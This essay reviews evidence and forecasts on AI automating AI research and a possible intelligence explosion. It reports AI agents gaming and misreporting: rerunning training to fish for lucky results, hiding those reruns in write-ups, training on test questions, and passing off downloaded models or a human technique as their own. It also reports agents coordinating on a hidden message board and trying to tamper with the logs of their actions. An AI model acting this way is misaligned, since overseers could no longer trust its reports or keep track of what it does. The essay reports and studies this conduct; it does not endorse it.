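Experiments can measure speed without relying on people's impressions of it. In early 2025, METR (2025) recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly decided, for each of their tasks, whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by about 20 per cent. METR also gave a few of the tasks to an AI agent working alone. Its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

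That result is now out of date, because the AI tools were much weaker than today's. The developers also knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. In newer data from METR (2026), returning developers finished their tasks an estimated 18 per cent faster with AI and new recruits an estimated 4 per cent faster, though neither estimate was clearly different from zero. Both estimates were probably too low, because many developers had become unwilling to do certain tasks without AI and left those tasks out of the experiment. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people who will work without it for comparison.

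Companies still rely on surveys, so the developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant. In 2025, the developers thought their tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI, when the tasks actually took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold, but nobody knows whether they did. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff on similar grounds, and also for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about risk.

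### Whether models are improving faster

Models can start improving faster even when AI isn't automating the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had over the previous two years. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. At that time, almost a year before the preview of Claude Code, AI wrote very little of Anthropic's code, so automated research probably didn't cause the speedup.

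Google's October report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, later called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International on 29 November. An interview is weaker evidence than a formal assessment, but both statements could be true. AI could be responsible for many of the latest improvements while other improvements get harder to find, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The situation may also have changed since Google did its analysis.

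METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on staff, compute and unreleased models. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, which would mean that AI alone had raised the pace about 1.8-fold.

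Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the earlier period in this comparison ran from March 2024 to October 2025. The doubling therefore comes on top of most of the acceleration that Epoch AI found. But METR's uncertainty range is about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and the estimate drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

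Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points to a smaller omission. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

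### How much productivity a doubling requires

Researchers disagree widely about how much more productive staff must become to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that it would take a roughly 40-fold gain, about ten times what the company observed. The post argues that about fivefold would be enough, if the gain means that people do the same work five times faster.

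The economists' model gives a figure between the two. If labour receives a third of research spending, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1, and researchers don't duplicate each other's work, then doubling the speed of progress takes eight (2³) times as much research labour. The 1.5-fold gain in the coding example would then speed up progress by about 15 per cent.

Anthropic later estimated a speed-up of just under two times. That makes the 40-fold requirement look too high, unless the company's staff became vastly more productive in a few months or AI helped in ways that the staff figure does not measure. Even a true doubling would not show that progress had reached the 15 per cent threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated for self-sustaining acceleration.

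They list the figures they would most like companies to publish: how quickly algorithms become more efficient inside each company, how each company divides research spending between people, data and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. OpenAI has moved a little in this direction. In November it published a second post called *Research acceleration* (2026), which sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs include a capability index, but also lines of code and numbers of experiments, which rise whether or not the work produces anything useful. The share of advances that AI produces would be more informative, and a company could publish it without revealing how any of those advances work.

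## Outside tests of AI doing AI research

AI companies don't publish the share of technical advances that AI produces, but outsiders can give a model a research problem and see what it invents.

### Inventing a training method

InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test from October 2026, uses a training technique that people had recently published, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye asked agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper, to invent a technique of their own that would beat a strong existing method. Each agent had no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours, or about four months on one specialised chip. It had to think of ideas, write code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

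Sol's technique at first seemed to achieve 35 per cent of the human technique's gain. But it made training much slower, and some of the gain had other causes. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye estimated 15 per cent, and even that seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both agents also overstated their results. When their ideas failed, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best one. If chance alone moves the score by about 1 point (one standard deviation) from run to run, the best of ten runs of a useless technique will look about 1.5 points better than the technique really is. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. People would therefore have to check every discovery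 such agents claimed.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, came out before Epoch AI had finished. Their training data probably included the human paper, so their task was closer to carrying out a known idea than inventing one. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the human technique, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, which suggests that agents have trouble both thinking of good ideas and making them work. The test covers only one technique, and another might have been easier to find.

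### The questions of two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on tasks with no score to improve. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public, and asked researchers who had written those papers to judge the results. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike what it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments.

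The agents handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computer setups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a clearer rewrite, but otherwise left the agents alone. Most of the project's collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The judges nevertheless rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the human authors' first ideas, but dropped them after quick tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent tried a few ways to detect unusual data and, when none worked, argued that no method could. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper, called that conclusion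 "a huge leap".

An AI reviewer read the agents' drafts in 15 rounds of revision. It never recommended acceptance, and it noticed many of the faults that the human judges later found. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, and they finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts to train better AI researchers. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would have accepted a good one.

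Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, since agents that could answer half of such questions well would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The cases are more useful for showing how agents fail, especially since GPT-5.6 Sol made most of the same mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues gave it the question about tables. It managed its money differently, though, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days, mostly before it began testing its best idea at a larger scale.

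The judges knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the team, which includes Kapoor and Narayanan, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team discloses this and has released the reviews so that others can check them. The team couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Those limits may also have lowered Fable 5's score in Epoch AI's test.

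### A machine-written paper that passed review

The AI Scientist, an earlier system from the company Sakana AI, generated its own research ideas and tested them. Chan and colleagues report that one of its papers passed anonymous peer review for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. A paper on the system appeared in *Nature* in March 2026, but the reviews took place in 2025, so the system used models that are now well out of date.

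Sakana had submitted three papers, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. The company then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Kirgis and colleagues point out how much luck such decisions involve. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. If a mediocre paper has a one in four chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of three such papers gets in is 58 per cent. Workshops also usually have lower standards than the main conference. The AI Scientist's result is therefore good evidence that software can take a small project from idea to finished paper, but weak evidence that the research was good.

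### Training small models against a score

Agents do much better at post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a small raw model, one target test and ten hours on a single chip. The agent must find its own data and choose its own methods. The overall score combines results from four raw models and seven tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and health advice.

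The best agent in March scored 23.2. By November, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 36.2, and a system of several cooperating agents, also called TrainExplorer, had reached 39.0. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap each agent closed between the raw models and their developers' finished versions.

| Who did the post-training | Score | Share of the gap closed |
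|---|---|---|
| Nobody (raw models) | 7.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 66% |
| TrainExplorer | 39.0 | 72% |
| The models' developers | 51.1 | 100% |

Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, so in little more than a year agents went from closing almost none of the gap to closing most of it.

On some tests, AI agents have trained models to higher scores than the models' developers did. One agent trained Google's small Gemma model to score 89 per cent at using software tools, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version. Google had far more computing power but wanted a model that could do many things, whereas the agent trained for a single test. TrainExplorer also beat the developers at tool use, scoring 92 on average to their 85, but it scored 11 to their 29 in competition mathematics and 35 to their 70 in creative writing.

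Some agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own. Rank and colleagues used another language model to detect this and gave those attempts the raw model's score.

*TrainExplorer* also describes agents' tendency to keep refining their first strategy, the weakness that ruined the two NeurIPS projects. Its remedy was to give the agents a library of more than 300 research papers to choose strategies from, and to have them change one part of the process at a time so they could see what helped. With the same underlying model, this raised the score from 31.7 to 39.0. Better organisation can therefore make up for some poor judgement, at least when a score shows which strategy is working. Developers can also train agents on scored tasks. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes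 a way to produce such tasks in large numbers, which could make agents better at post-training quite quickly.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. Clark (2026) reports in *Automating AI Research* that the longest horizon rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

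The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and about every 131 days since 2023, according to METR (2026). The slower rate multiplies the horizon by 3.6 a year and the faster one by almost 7. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the faster rate is temporary and will probably fall in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute.

The measure no longer works well for the best models because METR has too few tasks hard enough for them. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. For GPT-5.6 Sol, one estimate was 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours (less than two working days to more than five working years). R&D World reports that METR did not consider this a robust measurement and concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research.

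A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean AI can do half of a researcher's 12-hour tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer marks the answers, so work that a person would reject can still pass. The task times come from people who were new to the problem, so they are longer than someone who already knew the project would need. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment worked for days without breaking down, so the length of the project was not why they failed.

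### Why a quick score helps so much

A model that solves a problem in half of its attempts will find a correct answer within ten attempts 99.9 per cent of the time, if the attempts are independent and a computer can recognise a correct answer. Without such a check, the user cannot tell which of the ten answers are right. Real attempts are less independent. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon and always failed at another third, so repeated attempts would help only with the rest.

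The check also has to be quick, because training results vary by chance and small improvements take many runs to detect. Suppose a new idea makes a model 1 per cent better, while scores vary by 2 per cent from run to run. A researcher needs about 63 runs with the idea and 63 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. With NanoGPT, which takes about 85 seconds to train, doing all 126 runs one after another would take three hours. At ten hours each, they would take more than seven weeks, and at three months each, more than 31 years. Developers therefore try ideas on small models first, and someone has to judge which results will hold for large ones.

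Even when results are quick and inexpensive to score, agents have found some kinds of improvement much more easily than others. When METR ran agents on NanoGPT in July, the only gains GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found came from lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but people became the cheaper option once the budget passed some threshold of at most a few thousand dollars. METR compares the agents to an apple picker who can reach only the low branches, and who picks quickly at first but wouldn't double the harvest by going back a second time.

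In another set of NanoGPT runs, by the company Prime Intellect, the winning changes were refinements to the optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts the model during training. A person working on NanoGPT had earlier invented a new optimizer, Muon. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that Muon cut training time by 21 per cent, and other developers have since adopted it widely. However, agents may be starting to find harder improvements. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable 5 has set a record for training an image-recognition program quickly, a task on which earlier models made only shallow changes.

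### When agents choose what to study

The newest tests give agents more freedom but show the same weakness. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a study in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories spent 12 weeks doing experiments, mostly on small language models, and reviewing each other's work. People provided the topics and budgets. The agents produced few new ideas, but they were good at finding errors when they ran the code, and in the first laboratory 20 of 62 publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

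Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports on a benchmark of 25 machine learning problems in which agents have 12 hours and must design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell short of the target.

However, the gap seems to be closing on ordinary research work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including planning research projects, and marked the results as they would a colleague's. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each earned 65 per cent of the marks on average. In an earlier, smaller trial by Epoch researcher Anson Ho, AI had failed every task. But some coding is hard for AI. OpenAI's internal figures, reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, show agents failing 75 per cent of the company's complex inference coding tasks.

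### Whether the advances in mathematics carry over

Mathematics shows how far AI can get when a computer can check the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

AI research is harder to check than a mathematical proof. Lean gives the same result each time it checks a proof, so Claude could not have got a false one accepted by trying repeatedly until it got lucky, as Fable 5 tried to do with its training runs. A correct proof also stays correct, whereas a technique that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one. Mathematicians had agreed that the Riemann hypothesis was worth settling long before Claude existed. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment also started with a good question, but had to decide for themselves what evidence would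 answer it.

Yet automatic checking can't fully explain how Claude and Alpöge found the proof. Lean can reject a false step, but it doesn't score partial progress. They had to pick promising approaches and abandon bad ones without such a score, which the NeurIPS agents failed to do. Alpöge's months of guidance may have supplied much of that judgement. If so, the proof is better evidence for what an expert and an AI can do together than for what AI can do alone. Such collaboration could still speed up AI research a great deal, since AI companies employ many experts.

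Chan and colleagues consider it an open question how widely the training methods behind this progress will work. In mathematics and coding, models learn from which of their own attempts succeed. Much of AI research suits this approach better than biology does, because an agent can change a training program and quickly see the result. Progress is therefore most likely to carry over to tasks such as making code faster or raising a small model's score on a known test. It is less likely to help with deciding what to measure or predicting which small-scale results will hold in a training run that lasts months.

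Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their progress depends on that kind of judgement. If progress comes mostly from thousands of small, measurable improvements, agents may already have many of the skills they need. If it depends on occasional new ideas such as the transformer, Epoch AI's test is a better guide to what agents can do. So far, the best result on that test from a model that hadn't seen the answer is 15 per cent. Epoch AI plans to expand the test and repeat it as models improve.

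## How researchers and forecasters judge the hypothesis

People who know the same test results and company figures make very different forecasts. Some expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, while others doubt that the feedback loop is anywhere near strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

### What Chan and colleagues conclude

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors. Most work at universities and research organisations, but Jakub Pachocki works at OpenAI, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft, and Jack Clark and Anton Korinek at Anthropic (Korinek is also at the University of Virginia). AI companies may gain if investors expect an intelligence explosion. But the authors also call for governments to supervise and sometimes restrain these companies, so their interests are mixed.

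They expect AI to do most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They are more careful about whether this would cause an intelligence explosion, and give no probability. They think diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent one, find the evidence on compute mixed, and have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. Data is another unknown, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Models can learn from their own attempts instead, but that works less well in fields such as biology.

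Speed is dangerous partly because some defences take longer than the attacks they are meant to stop. AI might design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient. A second danger is that oversight can fail, and Chan and colleagues use the Hugging Face break-in to show how. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but they coordinated on a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Agents like these could also pass on their faults to the models they helped to build. A third danger is that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who saw this coming might attack first.

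These dangers might arrive more slowly than the intelligence explosion. AI could become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it masters other work, and new technologies would still need experiments, materials and permits.

Chan and colleagues give policymakers three priorities:

- Find out what is happening inside the companies. Governments could require them to report how much research AI does, how fast models improve and how they divide their research spending, and could place auditors inside them.
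- Develop ways to control the pace. These include a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, isolated networks for automated research, the power to shut down particular experiments, and methods of verifying international agreements.
- Prepare society. Governments need emergency plans for cyberattacks, pandemics, mass job losses and loss of control over AI, and citizens need ways to detect and challenge unlawful uses of it.

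The first priority is the easiest to justify, because the information would be useful even if it showed that no explosion was coming. A speed limit is harder to get right because it requires an agreed measure of capability. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse such powers to slow down every company except a favoured one. They want governments to prepare these tools in advance, since an explosion would move too fast for normal policymaking.

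### Forecasts of an explosion within a few years

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues returned to roughly that date in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). They forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is AI so good that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

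METR's assessment of Anthropic influenced them most. By their reading, AI had made the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November. So they tried several other methods. Simple extrapolations of recent trends gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's figure, the median was February 2027.

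The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Several use figures from Anthropic or METR's assessment of it, so one error could shift all of those. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80 per cent of that smaller increase, it would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.24, not 1.7. Salvaggio also points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public when it appeared. These are good reasons not to let one estimate move a forecast by years, though they do not show that METR was wrong.

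In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and finds it odd that so many people needed METR's report to believe what the companies had been saying for months. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, is among the most worried. He sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz, 2026).

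Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By autumn, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026).

The argument rests on a comparison with mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve problems from a high school competition, but in 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, in 88 hours. Ord objects that AI has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the Millennium problem without that ability, and that AI companies need the ability even less than mathematicians do. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas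 a company only needs a training method that works. Trying thousands of combinations of known ideas could therefore be very valuable to a company, even if it would teach mathematicians little.

Patel applies this even to the transformer, the usual example of a breakthrough that needed real insight. Researchers had already worked with attention, its central mechanism, before the 2017 paper, and Patel cites AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, persistence and wide reading might have been enough. But this is easier to see now that everyone knows which ideas to combine. The agents in Epoch AI's test also had many published ideas to draw on, and no agent matched the human technique. Patel's comparison is stronger for the many improvements that companies can test with little compute than for those that show their value only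 in a large training run.

### Why others expect slower progress

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They disagreed mainly about whether an explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the probability above 50 per cent, and Erdil put it at around 20 per cent because Erdil sees too little evidence that software could keep improving itself through many rounds of progress on a fixed stock of chips. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

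The gap is smaller than these dates make it look. A 20 per cent chance means odds of one to four, and 50 per cent means even odds, so someone would move from the first to the second after seeing evidence that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. Both men also think the world needs a plan for a possible explosion, though Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development.

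Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That puts it between 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale where 1 is self-sustaining, well below the 0.6 that Cunningham and colleagues estimated. At 0.2, an improvement of 1 per cent eventually adds up to 1.25 per cent once all its later effects are included, while at 0.6 it adds up to 2.5 per cent. The loop would fade in both cases, but at 0.6 moderately better AI might be enough to make it self-sustaining.

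*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's reasons. AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and compute. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating, but METR found one at Anthropic less than six weeks later. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Smith also cites, accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress requires more research spending than before. Rising costs are evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, but an explosion could still happen if the AI workforce grows even faster.

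In a second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam doubts that running many agents together would produce dramatic gains. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a similar point in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He accepts that models are becoming central to making new models, but expects so much friction that progress will be closer to linear than exponential. More agents bring more repetition, and companies still have to obtain chips and settle internal disputes over who gets to use them.

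Lambert also thinks the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving one score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. Lambert estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, which developers have to gain without making the model worse at other things. Agents' rapid progress on PostTrainBench since March doesn't refute this, because the benchmark has each agent train a model for a single test.

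In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) repeated these doubts in September and added two points. Companies can now set thousands of agents to work on a problem, which speeds up research for a while, but Lambert warns against mistaking this speedup for self-improvement, since it comes largely from more computing power. Lambert also expects AI to make designing and testing experiments ten times faster soon, but doesn't expect the same gain in forming hypotheses or in people's understanding of the results. A foundational breakthrough in AI that took real imagination would change Lambert's mind.

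Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck for a different reason. AI may take over any task that people can define clearly, but the work between tasks is essential and hard to define. When AI began to write nearly all the code at many software companies, they released products moderately faster but still needed engineers. Narayanan welcomes the bottleneck because it keeps people in control, and suggests regulating the use of AI to build its own successor without any human involvement. This position is close to that of Chan and colleagues, although Narayanan doubts that an explosion is near.

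### Whether language models are the wrong technology

Some well-known researchers go further and doubt that language models can lead to human-level AI. Yann LeCun argues that a system trained mainly on text lacks a working model of the physical world, and he left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to build AI that would have one. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told Patel in September 2025 that language models are a dead end because they learn to imitate what people write instead of learning from the results of their own actions. Marcus has long argued that language models need to be combined with systems that follow explicit rules.

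The results of 2026 weaken the claim that language models can only repeat what people have already written, but they don't refute these three critics equally. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude fits Marcus's view quite well, because it combined a language model with Lean, which checks every step by explicit rules. Sutton can point out that recent gains in mathematics and coding came largely from reinforcement learning, though developers applied it to the language models he had called a dead end. Mathematics hardly tests LeCun's claim about the physical world. Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, which would be a better test.

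Even Patel agrees with part of the criticism. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) says that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 can automate all office work.

But language models could start an explosion if they were good enough at research to find a better technology. Kokotajlo expects that once AI has automated research, weaknesses such as the need for enormous amounts of data will disappear fairly quickly. Even if LeCun and Sutton are right about where human-level AI must come from, it may not be far away. Their doubts count against an explosion mainly if finding the better technology takes the abilities that language models lack.

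### What larger groups of experts think

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some of the researchers about a version of the explosion argument: if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Slightly more than half of those asked thought the argument had at least an even chance of being broadly correct.

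The question was about what would follow if AI did nearly all research, so the answers don't show when researchers expected that to happen. It also covered technology in general, and faster progress there is a stronger claim than faster progress in AI alone. The survey is three years old, so its respondents had not seen reasoning models or agents that can work for hours, and they may think differently today.

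Researchers John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill gave more recent answers on Patel's podcast. Lambert had GPT-6 Astra summarise their answers, and the table is based on that summary.

| Time until | Schulman | Millidge | O'Neill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do a month of ordinary office work | about 1 year, unevenly | about 3 years | 1 to 2 years |
| AI makes AI researchers 10 times as productive | about 2 years | finds 2 years plausible | 5 to 10 years |
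| AI beats top experts at all work done on a computer | 3 to 4 years | about 5 years in the areas companies focus on | 5 to 10 years |

Three people can't represent a profession, but their reasons are informative. O'Neill expects AI to handle ordinary office work sooner than Millidge does, but thinks a tenfold gain for researchers is much further away than Schulman does. O'Neill sees the obstacle as absorbing information and deciding which experiment to run next, which is also where the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment failed. None of the three expects AI to beat top experts at everything by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project gives that outcome a 35 to 65 per cent chance.

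### Whose forecasts deserve weight

One way to choose between forecasters is to compare their records. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the last 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months.

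Todd also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Todd expected models to score 32 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

The AI Futures Project has also graded its own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75. The scenario was therefore too fast, but closer to what happened than most people who had thought it absurd. However, their forecast dates have moved back and forth. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly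 changed and that they were somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, they brought their dates forward sharply.

These records favour people who expected fast progress, but they cover only 18 months. AI improved unusually quickly during that time, so anyone inclined to expect fast progress would have scored well, whether or not their reasons were sound. Lambert recalls that the main dangers people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not appear when predicted.

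The scored forecasts were also mostly about things like benchmarks and revenue, which people can predict fairly well by extending a trend. An explosion would break the trend. Someone could have forecast every benchmark correctly without knowing whether the returns to research effort are above 1. The records are therefore a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI won't be able to do some task in the next year or two, but a much weaker guide to what will happen once AI can do most research. Company leaders' forecasts deserve particular caution because, although these leaders have a better record than most and know more than outsiders, they also have the most to gain from being believed.

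### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some of these people are answering different questions. Mowshowitz notes that "timelines" can refer to the first AI system with a particular ability, its first effects on the physical world, the point after which people can no longer change course, or an open takeover by AI.

| Who | What they are forecasting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that could replace all of a company's human AI researchers | probably in 2027 |
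| Mowshowitz | The same | somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano | AI powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Kokotajlo | An explosion that leads to AI more competent than any human expert | over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | around 20% before 2029 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 |

Christiano's estimate of one in three and Kokotajlo's of 50 per cent concern different events and different dates, so they don't conflict. Lifland and colleagues, like Christiano, assume in their forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments did slow it down and the predicted events didn't happen on time, that wouldn't show that the forecasters had misjudged the technology.

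Other disputes are about what to call the same future. Suppose AI triples the pace of progress, which then stays constant. Lambert could call this lossy self-improvement, while someone with a loose definition could call it an intelligence explosion. Richard Ngo, whom Lambert quotes, expects something like this. He thinks superintelligence won't arrive within eight years, but things will move so fast that people who predicted it will feel they were right.

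The factual disagreements are fewer. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how far software can improve on a fixed stock of chips. Patel and Lambert disagree about whether AI companies advance mainly by testing many small ideas, which suits today's agents, or by judging how to combine them. Everyone also has to decide how far to trust METR's estimate from one company. Some of this should become clearer in 2027. If Anthropic's progress goes from twice its old pace to four or five times without a matching increase in compute, Erdil's and Naam's arguments will be much weaker. If it stays near twice the old pace while AI does a growing share of the research, that would suggest that the remaining human work or the growing difficulty of new ideas is holding it back, as Lambert expects.

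Smith doubts that whether an intelligence explosion happens matters as much as people in the AI industry think. In an introduction to Naam's essay, Smith argues that AI in 2040 will look godlike whether or not an explosion happens in 2027. That may be true, but a country that needs five years to strengthen its hospitals and power grids against attack would have time to do so if such AI arrived in 2040, but not in 2028.
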